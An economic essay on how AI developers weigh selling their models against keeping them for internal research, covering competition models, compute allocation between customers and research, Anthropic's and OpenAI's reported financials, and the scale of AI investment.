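Anthropic may have experienced a mild version of this. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, but only to $16.8 billion in the third, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth to several months in which Anthropic's models were weaker than OpenAI's in practical use. Understanding AI suggests another possible explanation, that demand for Anthropic's coding assistant and other products is close to saturation. If Mowshowitz is right, even a short period without the best product on sale can cost a developer a lot of revenue.

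The argument from competition depends on a rival having something similar to sell. A developer with a system well ahead of everyone else's could wait to sell it, because no rival could offer customers anything as good.

Customers also know things about their own work that an AI developer doesn't. Some chemists at Enveda, a drug developer, had been spending up to 75% of their time on manufacturing documents. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%* reports that in a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had caught and seven more, and cut the checking time from more than 25 hours to under three. Enveda had the drug, the documents and chemists who knew which tasks took the most time. Anthropic says the best way to find such bottlenecks is to take part in real drug programmes.

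A human-level system would weaken this reason to sell, since by definition it has most of the general knowledge of skilled people in the trade. It would still lack a company's private records, licences and relationships with suppliers and buyers, but the developer learns more about the customer's business from each partnership.

### Copies that could start their own companies

If an AI can do everything a firm's staff do, its developer could make and sell the firm's product itself and keep the whole profit. Patel made this argument to Amodei, who expects AI within a few years that he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Patel said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run a real country of geniuses. If JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to hire them, he said, "they'll start their own company." He added that if clinical trials delayed their drug company's revenue by a year,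 the geniuses could work on better AI in the meantime.

Amodei answered that trials would go much faster, but not infinitely fast. He added that a developer that bought enough compute for the geniuses arriving in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if they came in mid-2028. That risk explains why a developer doesn't buy as many chips as Patel would, but not why it should rent out the copies it can already run.

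Whether a developer sells its AI or keeps it depends on which earns more. Suppose an hour of AI work adds $100 to the profits of an established drug company but only $40 to those of a drug company the developer starts itself. A developer with no rivals could charge the established company close to $100 an hour, so it should sell. If competition from developers with similar AI pushes the price down to $10, the developer earns more by starting its own drug company, even though it is worse at the business.

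That advantage may not last. The same rivals would also rent AI for $10 an hour to every other drug company, and competition from those companies would shrink the developer's $40 too. To keep the profit, the developer needs something others can't rent, such as a better AI, a laboratory or a patent.

Exclusive use is worth the most in quantitative trading, where firms use software to profit from small differences in price. A former trader argued this in a 2026 essay, using the example of a bitcoin price that differs by 1% between two exchanges. If $100 million a year passes through the gap, a firm that alone knows of it can earn $1 million. If that firm tells a second one, competition may narrow the gap to 0.5%, and the two would split $500,000 evenly. On this reasoning, a developer whose AI finds such gaps should never sell it to traders.

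The essay expected AI companies to keep their best models for their own businesses, such as trading, and sell the public weaker ones. Its author doubted that sales alone would ever cover the cost of training, because open models catch up within 6 to 12 months and users can switch easily. The author estimated that the trading industry earns about $200 billion a year, and that a developer could build a trading arm that made $1 billion or more in under a year.

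One sceptical reader asked why shopping centres and airports rent space to coffee shops instead of running the shops themselves. The author replied that coffee shops have thin margins and small markets, so the landlord would gain little by running them. The reader also asked how much the market would have to change before other businesses raised a developer's value more than building better AI would. The author answered that building AI makes no money by itself, and that the business today is selling access to it. Another reader thought developers would enter the software business first, because executives at AI companies don't have the skills to run a drug company.

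Later events count against the essay's main premise, because Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 while earning substantially all of its revenue from its AI tools. A developer that captured a tenth of all trading income would also earn only about $20 billion a year, a quarter of Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of October. Most wages pay for work whose value doesn't depend on secrecy. A company that automates its payroll, for example, gains about as much whether or not its competitors do the same.

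A developer can also lose AI sales by running its own business. Anthropic supplies AI to Genentech, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk. The Korea Times, citing two people familiar with the company, reports that customers may worry it will learn from their competing drug programmes, even though it walls off their data. Partly for this reason, Anthropic runs no clinical trials for now. Its head of life sciences said it was not competing with companies that make their money by bringing drugs to market. Anthropic's five largest customers paid it about $1.7 billion each, on average, in the first nine months of 2026. A new drug business would have to earn a great deal to make up for losing one such customer.

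### Epoch AI's case that ordinary work is worth more than research

A developer that keeps its AI for research is betting that research is the most valuable thing AI can do. The research group Epoch AI argues in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that this is very likely wrong for the economy as a whole. The essay responds to Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had all named faster science as one of AI's greatest benefits.

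Epoch AI first estimates how much formal research and development (R&D) has added to economic growth. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of this to R&D that private firms paid for. Adding publicly funded R&D brings the total to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth. Investment in equipment, buildings and other capital accounts for about half. The rest comes from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

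According to the essay, a 1% increase in labour raises American output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Some economists think R&D matters more than the official figures suggest, but even if it caused all productivity growth, an influential 2020 estimate implies that a 1% increase in R&D would raise output by about 0.3%, half the effect of labour. A firm also captures only part of the value of its research, because competitors and customers benefit too.

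Epoch AI also doubts that AI will automate science before other work. It judged that AI could do only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, which include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples, by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. An AI able to do the whole job could probably do most other jobs too. Epoch AI concludes that developers will earn more from agents that can browse the internet, use commercial software and do standard office work than from AI with the reasoning ability of a Nobel laureate.

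These figures come from an economy in which research grew slowly, and elasticities describe small changes, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if the number of researchers rose a hundredfold. The medical example also applies poorly to AI research, most of which happens on a computer. Much of it is programming, the work that AI has taken over fastest and that customers already pay for. The same system can therefore do AI research and be sold to customers, and a developer that wants both has to decide how to divide its chips between them more than which AI to build.

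A more basic objection is that Epoch AI measures value to society, while a developer in a race decides by value to itself. Suppose two developers each sell $50 billion of AI a year. One uses its AI for research and releases a better model. Total sales rise by $5 billion a year, and another $20 billion moves from the rival to the winner, so the winner gains $25 billion. Statistics for the whole economy don't capture the $20 billion, because the rival's loss cancels it out. Both developers therefore have reason to do more research than Epoch AI's figures would justify. If both succeed, neither takes customers from the other, but each still pays for the research.

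Epoch AI considered whether AI research might be a special case, since better algorithms would let a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, and these could find still better algorithms. It thought this would probably stall because research also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and below 1 the scarcer input holds back output. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. With that value, the improvement would stop before algorithms became ten times as efficient, but Epoch AI had no good estimate for AI research. Even if research is limited in this way, a developer in a race only needs to get further than its rivals.

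### How the number of sellers changes the incentive

In his interview with Patel, Amodei compared AI to cloud computing, where the cost of entry limits the market to three or four companies that earn moderate profits. He said the likely result was a Cournot equilibrium, in which each firm chooses how much to supply given what the others supply, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total supplied.

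Suppose that customers will buy Q units of AI work at a price of 130 − Q dollars, and that each unit costs $10 to provide. If two firms supply a and b units, the first earns

(130 − a − b − 10) × a = (120 − a − b) × a

The first firm's profit is largest when its output is a = (120 − b) / 2, where b is the second firm's output. The same holds for the second firm, so each supplies 40 units. The price is then $50, and each firm earns $40 per unit, or $1,600 in total. If one of them supplied 41 units, the price would fall to $49 and that firm's profit to $1,599. With three firms, each subtracts the other two firms' output from 120 and supplies half of the remainder, or 30 units. The price falls to $40, and each firm earns $900.

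| Firms | Units each supplies | Price | Gross margin | Gross profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | $70 | 86% | $3,600 |
| 2 | 40 | $50 | 80% | $1,600 |
| 3 | 30 | $40 | 75% | $900 |
| 4 | 24 | $34 | 71% | $576 |

Margins fall slowly as firms enter, but profit per firm falls fast, and that profit has to cover the cost of training. If keeping up with the best models costs each firm $700, three firms each make $200 after paying that. If a fourth entered, each of the four would lose $124, so it stays out.

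Now suppose that one of the three stops selling, which earned it $900, and keeps its AI for research. The other two raise their output from 30 to 40 units each, the price rises from $40 to $50, and each earns $700 more. A developer that withdraws from the market therefore helps its rivals pay for their next models. It may still withdraw if it expects research to bring a lasting lead worth more than the $900 plus the advantage its rivals gain from the extra money.

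Cournot's model depends on firms committing to a quantity. If products were identical and each firm could serve every customer who wanted to buy, two sellers would be enough to push the price down to the $10 cost, because either could win the whole market by undercutting the other slightly. Developers can't expand so freely, because they book much of their compute years ahead, before they know what customers will want. Amodei also expects margins to survive because models differ in style and strengths more than cloud services do.

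### Open models and falling prices

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the differences between advanced models may narrow. *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, in Hürriyet Daily News, cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail closed ones by about four months on average. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

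Prices have fallen much further for a fixed level of performance than for the best models. The investment research firm Morningstar calculates that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given quality fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and November 2026, from $17 to 50 cents. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. A developer can charge a premium for its newest system only until others match it.

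Data from Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to different models, show both effects. Open models handled more than half of the text there in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Since Anthropic processed less than half of the text, its customers must have paid at least almost twice as much per word as customers of other models. Vercel's users are programmers who can change models easily, so a hospital or bank would probably switch more slowly.

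Patel argued that this kind of margin is never secure. Customers pay extra only for the gap between the best model and the next-best alternative, so a developer that stopped training new models would make a profit for about two months. Amodei thought that profits could continue once spending on training levelled off. In an example with invented figures, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and earns $4 billion. The model makes a $2 billion profit, but the company still loses money because it is spending $10 billion on the next one.

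Anthropic's accounts give Patel's argument some support. Most software companies can sell a product for years after they develop it, while Anthropic depends on models from the past six months. OnlyCFO therefore recalculated Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026, counting half of its research and development spending as a cost of serving customers, and got about 55.5%. That share is arbitrary, but a margin of that size would still leave room for profit.

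Low margins on selling AI reduce what a developer loses by keeping it for its own use, but they also reduce what it gains by using the AI in its own business, because competitors can rent similar AI for almost nothing. Keeping the system is clearly better only if the developer has an advantage that others can't quickly copy. In AI research, that advantage may be the system itself.

### If AI makes AI easy to build

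Amodei said the comfortable market he described could end if AI models can build AI models. That ability could spread through the whole economy and leave no company in any industry with much protection from competitors. He placed this far beyond the arrival of his country of geniuses. Patel thought the problem might affect AI developers in particular, because AI research depends heavily on intellectual ability, which would by then be plentiful, and new AI algorithms already spread faster than most technologies.

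A developer that sold a system able to do AI research would give its customers the means to compete with it. In the Cournot example, suppose that cheap AI researchers cut the cost of keeping up with the best models from $700 to $100. The market would have room for 11 firms instead of three. The price would fall from $40 to $20, and each firm's gross profit would be $100, just enough to cover the cost of keeping up. Entry would be harder than in this example if most of the $700 paid for chips, because a newcomer with excellent algorithms would still need data centres to train and run its models.

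This gives a developer a reason to keep its best AI researcher for its own staff and sell a version that is weaker at AI research but good at other work. Customers would pay nearly as much for the weaker version, since few of them want to build AI. The developer could also delay releasing the full system. If open models stayed four months behind its best system, a year's delay would mean competing with comparable open models from the first day of sales. But some imitators train their models on the answers of the systems they copy, which they can't do before release, so a delay would slow them down and could extend the developer's lead beyond four months.

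## How a developer divides its compute between customers and research

A developer that sells its AI and also uses it for research makes two decisions about compute. It first decides how much to buy, a year or two before the chips start running, when it can only guess at customer demand. Once the compute arrives, the developer divides it between customers and research, which here includes training, experiments and the staff's own use of the AI.

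### Amodei's example

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei used an example with round numbers to describe what he expected the industry's economics to look like in a year or two. A developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, using half to serve customers and half to train new models. Customers pay it $150 billion, so it makes a profit of $50 billion before salaries and other costs.

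The developer owes the $100 billion however much it sells. If customers want more than it expected, it earns more but has fewer chips left for research, and the reverse is true if they want less. The table applies Amodei's ratio, $3 of revenue for each $1 of compute that serves customers, to three levels of demand.

| Revenue from customers | Compute that serves them | Compute left for research | Profit or loss |
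|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $30 billion | $70 billion | −$10 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | +$50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | +$110 billion |

Amodei concluded that a developer makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it. Patel took this to mean that Anthropic expected profits only because it was buying too little compute. Amodei disagreed, saying that a developer with perfect forecasts would be profitable every year. That is true as long as the share of compute that goes to research is smaller than the gross margin. In the example, serving customers costs $1 of every $3 they pay, so the gross margin is 67%, and the developer breaks even when 67% of its compute goes to research.

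### Why buying a year too early can ruin a developer

If Anthropic's run-rate revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would rise from about $10 billion at the start of 2026 to $100 billion at the end of that year and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. Amodei told Patel that buying enough compute for $1 trillion in revenue would mean committing to pay $1 trillion a year for five years.

If growth came a year late, the developer would owe $1 trillion a year while earning $100 billion. If revenue grew fivefold each year instead of tenfold, it would earn $250 billion. Amodei said that even $800 billion in revenue would bankrupt the company. This is plausible, because the shortfall would be $200 billion in a single year and, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised only $141 billion in total by October 2026.

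A developer can be right about the technology and still make this mistake, because revenue may come later. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei expected a "country of geniuses" within one or two years, but thought trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two to follow, and could imagine it taking five.

Without the risk of bankruptcy, a developer should buy far more compute. If a dollar of compute brings in $3 when customers need it, it is worth buying when the chance of that demand is above one in three. So a developer that saw a 40% chance of another year of tenfold growth should buy enough compute for it, and could still use any chips that customers didn't need for research. Amodei's caution makes sense because the loss in the other 60% of cases would bankrupt the company. He said that Anthropic had bought enough for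 strong growth but not for another tenfold increase.

The developer could try to rent out its spare chips. This works if only one developer has misjudged demand, but if AI sells more slowly than everyone expected, the developer's rivals will have spare chips too. A company with a large business outside AI runs less risk. Ma notes that Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026 and Alphabet up to $185 billion. Either could survive a mistake that would ruin a company that depends on AI sales.

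### How the forecast for 2026 turned out

Anthropic made the opposite mistake. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports that, according to Amodei, the company had planned for about tenfold growth in 2026 but by May was on pace for 80-fold growth. Customers complained about outages and usage limits on Claude. Anthropic then rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with about 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceXAI, which makes the rival model Grok.

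SpaceXAI could spare Colossus 1 partly because the data centre mixes several types of chip. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that this made it poorly suited to training Grok, but that Anthropic could use it to serve customers. So a developer partly decides how to split its compute when it chooses which chips to buy or rent, long before it knows how much research it will want to do.

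Anthropic's growth then slowed, and its run-rate revenue at the end of October was nine times its level at the end of 2025. The forecast for the year was not far off, but the growth came early. At the end of July, run-rate revenue was already almost twice what steady tenfold annual growth would have produced.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, or 58% of its $17 billion revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026). About half of that spending, $5.0 billion, went to short-term contracts, which Anthropic said cost significantly more than its long-term ones. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

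The higher price of short-term compute may explain the whole loss. If short-term compute costs 13% more than the same compute under a long-term contract, a better forecast would have saved about $575 million of the $5.0 billion. "Significantly more" probably means more than 13%. Anthropic plans to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity, and Dina cites TechCrunch's view that the weaker margin is more likely temporary than lasting.

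Some people think Anthropic was too cautious about buying compute. Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, argues that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was right to buy aggressively and that Anthropic will suffer for underestimating demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record spending on data centres was not buying enough compute to meet demand across the industry.

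But OpenAI's approach was expensive too. It had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked audited accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI could sustain such losses only while investors kept funding them, and Axios reported that its spending had made investors less keen on its shares. High demand in 2026 doesn't show that betting on it was wise, because Amodei was worried about years when demand turns out to be low.

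### A formula for the research share

Once the compute has arrived, the developer has to weigh sales now against better AI later. The formula below is an illustration built on Amodei's example, and the value it puts on research is invented. The developer chooses the research share x to make this sum as large as possible:

rC(1 − x) + V ln(xC)

C is the developer's total compute, in billions of dollars, and r is the revenue each dollar of compute earns when it serves customers, so the first term is revenue. The second term is the value of research, where V is how much the developer cares about research and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm means that each doubling of research compute adds the same value, so the tenth billion dollars adds much less than the first. Amodei said models improve in this way with more training.

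Moving one more dollar of compute from customers to research loses r dollars of revenue and adds V/(xC) dollars of value. At the best split the two are equal, which gives

x = V / (rC)

| Revenue per dollar of compute serving customers (r) | Value of research (V) | Best research share when C = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 50% |
| 3 | 240 | 80% |
| 4 | 150 | 37.5% |

In the first row, which matches Amodei's example, raising the research share from 50% to 70% would reduce revenue by $60 billion (3 × 20) and add about $50 billion of value (150 × ln 1.4), leaving the developer about $10 billion worse off.

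Amodei used the same argument when Patel asked why a developer that expected rapid progress would devote only 50% of its compute to research. Amodei said that going to 70% would make the model only 1.4 times as large, so the developer might do better to spend the extra $20 billion on serving customers or hiring engineers. Patel replied that even after diminishing returns, one more genius might be worth a lot.

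Two people could agree that research has logarithmic returns and still disagree about how much compute it should get. Raising research's share from 50% to 70% makes the developer better off if V is above about $178 billion, because the gain, V × ln 1.4, then exceeds the $60 billion that the move costs. This threshold is only about a fifth higher than the value of V that makes 50% the best share. Amodei's argument therefore depends on how much research is worth, which his example doesn't settle.

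Because the gains and losses nearly cancel, a developer loses little by devoting somewhat too much or too little compute to research. In the example, a research share 20 percentage points too high costs it about $10 billion and one 20 points too low about $17 billion, compared with revenue of $150 billion. Developers with similar customers and chips could therefore choose quite different splits and lose little.

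The formula also implies that the amount of research compute, xC, equals V/r and does not depend on C. If C doubled to $200 billion and nothing else changed, the developer would keep $50 billion of compute for research and use all the new chips to serve customers, so the research share would fall to 25%. With r unchanged, the share stays at 50% only if V doubles as well. That is plausible for a growing company, because a model that raises revenue by 10% is worth more to a company with more revenue. The developer would also have to cut prices to find enough customers for the new chips, which would lower r and lead it to use some of those chips for research.

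### What research is worth to a developer

V is the developer's estimate of what better AI will bring it. A 1% increase in research compute is worth 1% of V. In Amodei's example, that is $1.5 billion, and a doubling is worth about $104 billion. The estimate includes future sales, lower costs for running later models and customers won from rivals. It also includes what the developer thinks it would gain by reaching superintelligence first, which has no market price. Two developers with identical finances may divide their compute differently because one expects superintelligence in two years and the other in ten.

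AI that does research could raise V, because chips would then run AI researchers as well as experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which human researchers and AI together find better algorithms, which make the next AI more capable and able to find more of them. A dollar of research compute then produces value through both the model it helps build and the research that model does.

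Developers already use AI heavily in their own research. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work from August 2026 and took part in more than 90% of it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents (AI systems that work on tasks by themselves) running at once on its internal platform.

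Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling about every month in autumn 2026. At that rate, spending that started at 1% of research compute would reach 100% in under seven months, so the doubling has to stop soon. While it continues, customers compete with the developer's own staff for use of a finished model.

AI may still do less for research than these figures suggest. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

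Cunningham and colleagues list other obstacles, including too few chips for experiments. If AI proposes a thousand experiments and the developer can run only ten, another thousand proposals add little. But the shortage also makes each chip that runs experiments more valuable, which gives a developer with plenty of AI researchers a strong reason to take chips from its customers. The shortage could therefore both slow research and raise the share of compute that goes to it.

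### Where logarithmic returns might fail

The logarithm describes how a model's performance rises with training, but customers pay for usefulness, which can jump when performance crosses a threshold. Coding agents crossed one in late 2025, and revenue rose sharply. A developer that believes its next model will cross another should put much more compute into research than the formula implies, while one that has just crossed a threshold might do better to use more of its compute to serve customers.

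Returns to research may also diminish more slowly than a logarithm implies. Gan's scenario uses the square root of research compute. If the value of research follows a square root, scaled so that research's best share is again 50%, a 60% rise in that value would move the best share to 100%, compared with 80% under the logarithm. A rise in r from 3 to 4 would cut the best share from 50% to 28%, compared with 37.5% under the logarithm. The square root therefore makes the developer's decision much more sensitive to its beliefs, and nobody outside the developers has the data to tell which curve is right.

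If AI research speeds itself up, the returns to research compute could increase for a while. A developer would then not want to stop at any middle share, since each chip moved to research would make the next one worth more there. In a rough calculation from existing data, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it was getting stronger.

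The formula also covers only one year. If V reached 300 in Amodei's example, the best choice would be to put all compute into research and stop selling. But the developer would have no revenue to pay for next year's compute, so one that plans ahead should keep some customers unless it expects to finish its research before the money runs out. The formula can also be wrong when V is small. Its best research share is always above zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but a real developer could give up training and run someone else's open model.

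### How developers have split their compute

The accounts show a larger share of compute going to research than Amodei's half. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, $5 billion of it on R&D and $2 billion on inference. Most of the R&D compute probably went to experiments and unreleased models, with only a small part going to the final training runs for the models OpenAI sold.

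This complicates Amodei's argument that spending 70% of compute on research lets a developer train a model 1.4 times as large. Suppose, for illustration, that final training runs took a tenth of research compute. In Amodei's example, that would be $5 billion out of $50 billion. A developer could then make its model 1.4 times as large for another $2 billion, and the other $18 billion would pay for experiments. Whether the extra 20 percentage points are worth it therefore depends mostly on how much the developer learns from experiments, and model size is a poor measure of that.

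Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running them for customers. The first figure comes from a press report, and Epoch AI calculated the second from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. It calls both figures somewhat speculative. It treats the $4.1 billion as covering all R&D compute, so the figure doesn't separate final training runs from experiments.

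Anthropic's prospectus allows a better estimate for 2026. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and up to $640 million for free users, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

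| Developer and period | Research compute | Compute serving paying customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 71% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | at most $1.02 billion | at least 52% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | at most $2.38 billion | at least 66% |
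| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The two half-year figures are shares of all Anthropic's compute, including free use. The other shares leave out free use where the developer did not report it separately. The last two rows are Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, and Epoch AI took their figures from the accounts disclosed at that time.

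A developer may devote a large share of its compute to research because it believes strongly in research or because it has few customers. Z.ai earned $27 million in the first half of 2025 and needed only $9 million of compute to serve its customers, so its 95% research share shows little about how it would divide its compute if it had much more demand from paying customers.

In 2026, Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its compute. Amodei had told Patel that a developer chooses how much compute to buy and demand determines how it is split between customers and research. By that rule, high demand should have left less for research. Yet the research share rose from at least 52% to at least 66% in a year, while Anthropic limited how much its customers could use Claude. So a developer that is short of chips can ration its customers to protect its research, and Amodei's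 rule may work better when demand falls short of a developer's compute than when it exceeds it.

Anthropic also earned more from each dollar of compute that served paying customers, taking in $16.3 billion in revenue from $2.38 billion of compute, or about $6.80 per dollar, compared with $3 in Amodei's example. Under the formula, a higher r should move chips to customers. If Anthropic nonetheless chose its split by the formula, V for the half-year was about $41 billion (6.8 × 5.93), two and a half times its revenue. In that case, a 1% increase in research compute would have cost about $59 million and been worth about $400 million to the company.

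That figure is probably too high, because an extra dollar of compute for customers would have earned less than the average of $6.80. Many customers pay a flat monthly fee, so their extra use of Claude brings in nothing at first. Anthropic also pays part of its revenue to the cloud companies that sell its AI. Still, the plan to have AI improve AI, which Mowshowitz found in the prospectus, suggests that Anthropic values research highly.

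Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and that its spending has since grown about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's has grown threefold. OpenAI still spends more. According to Epoch AI, its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent about $18.8 billion in the first nine months of the year.

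Brockman's testimony implies that OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025. The leaked accounts support this, since Cape Fear Advisors reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. These figures don't separate compute for customers from compute for research, so the latest published split is still the estimate for 2024, when OpenAI's business was much smaller.

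Customers' share of compute spending can also differ from their share of chips. If Anthropic used its $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 only for customers, and that compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, customers would account for about 51% of the spending but 40% of the chips. Both assumptions are invented, but any difference in price between the two kinds of contract distorts the split in this way. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers log every job in GPU-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. This would remove the distortion if developers also adjusted for differences between types of chip.

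*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, proposes that the public should be able to see how developers allocate compute. Anthropic's first snapshot covered one week in July, when 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety. One week can't show a trend, and a large training run that started or ended that week would have changed the percentage.

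Anthropic's prospectus does not explain how the company decides its split. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic runs its compute as one shared resource, so the same chip may be counted under customers one day and research the next. The public accounts also do not divide research compute between training, experiments and copies of the AI that work as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues count the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and inference as one of the biggest unknowns in judging whether AI progress will speed itself up. A rise in Anthropic's research share from 60% to 70% could mean a larger model, more experiments or more copies of the AI working as researchers, which would affect the pace of AI progress differently.

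## How money, chips, electricity and workers move toward AI

A developer that wants more compute for its customers and its research has to get chips, electricity and skilled workers that would have gone to someone else, or wait for suppliers to provide more. Its sales pay for part of this, and investors who expect much larger sales later pay for the rest.

### From an expected profit to a new factory

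Money starts moving toward AI when investors come to expect more profit from it. Suppose investors see a 50% chance that a developer will earn $100 billion a year from the fifth year onward, and nothing otherwise, and that they require a return of 10% a year. If that income were certain, it would be worth about $683 billion today, so the company is worth half of that, or $342 billion. If a strong new model raises the chance to 60%, the company is worth $410 billion, even though its earnings haven't changed. To raise $40 billion by selling new shares, it now has to give up 8.9% of its ownership instead of 10.5%. Lenders offer better terms too, because a more valuable company is less likely to default.

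The developer and its rivals then try to buy chips. Suppose demand rises by half at every price, chip makers can raise output by only 10% in the first year, and buyers cut their purchases in proportion to any price rise. The price goes up 36% (1.5 / 1.1). Once new factories bring output to 40% above its starting level, the price falls to 7% above its own starting level. Until then, the high price drives away buyers who value chips less and gives suppliers the money and a reason to build. The same process applies to memory, electricity and experienced researchers, though the delay differs for each.

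### Present profit, expected profit and total output

Some of this investment would be profitable even if AI never improved. For example, a cloud company has a reason to buy a new chip now if it can rent it out today for more than the chip costs. Other investment will be profitable only if AI revenue grows beyond its present level.

Anthropic's contracts fail that test. The company disclosed $900.9 billion of spending commitments before its share sale, according to NDTV Profit, of which about $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. That averages about $106 billion a year from October 2026, more than the company's run-rate revenue of $81 billion. The $70.7 billion due in the first twelve months would fit within current revenue but leave only about $10 billion for staff, fees to cloud companies and everything else.

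Neither kind of investment necessarily makes the world richer. When an electrician leaves an apartment project to work on a data centre, the data centre gains labour that the apartment project loses. Total output rises when the boom employs people and machines that were idle, or when the new equipment makes work more productive. Imports don't count towards a country's measured output, so if an American company spends $100 on a data centre and $60 of it goes on imported chips, American output rises by at most $40.

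Chip supply has grown through both higher spending and better chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Spending by the largest buyers has grown about 70% a year, and chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together these give 2.2-fold annual growth, close to the estimated rate. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of that growth comes from higher spending and the rest from better chips.

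### How large the boom is

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 84% more than a year earlier, and also 84% of what they spent in all of 2024. They plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. These totals include some spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but leave out AI data centres built by other companies. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that total AI investment was on course to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output or 3% of American GDP.

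Historians roughly estimate that British railway building peaked in 1847 at about 7% of national income. American telecoms companies invested a little over 1% of GDP at the peak of their boom in 2000. AI investment, at 3% of American GDP, is well above the telecoms peak but less than half the railway peak. This overstates AI's share, because the 3% divides worldwide spending by American output alone. But if AI investment kept growing 70% a year and the American economy 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, the figure would pass 7% in 2028.

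Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the spending. In December 2025, analysts expected the five largest builders of data centres, or hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). 王 (2026) reports in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* that by October the industry expected the largest technology companies to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027.

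Railway lines also last longer than AI chips. Companies could run trains for decades on the lines they built in the 1840s. If an AI chip lasts five years, a company must replace a fifth of its chips every year to keep the same number running.

### Cash, bonds and shares

Until 2025, the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of their own income. Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was growing 70% a year while their operating cash flow was growing 23%, and projected that spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

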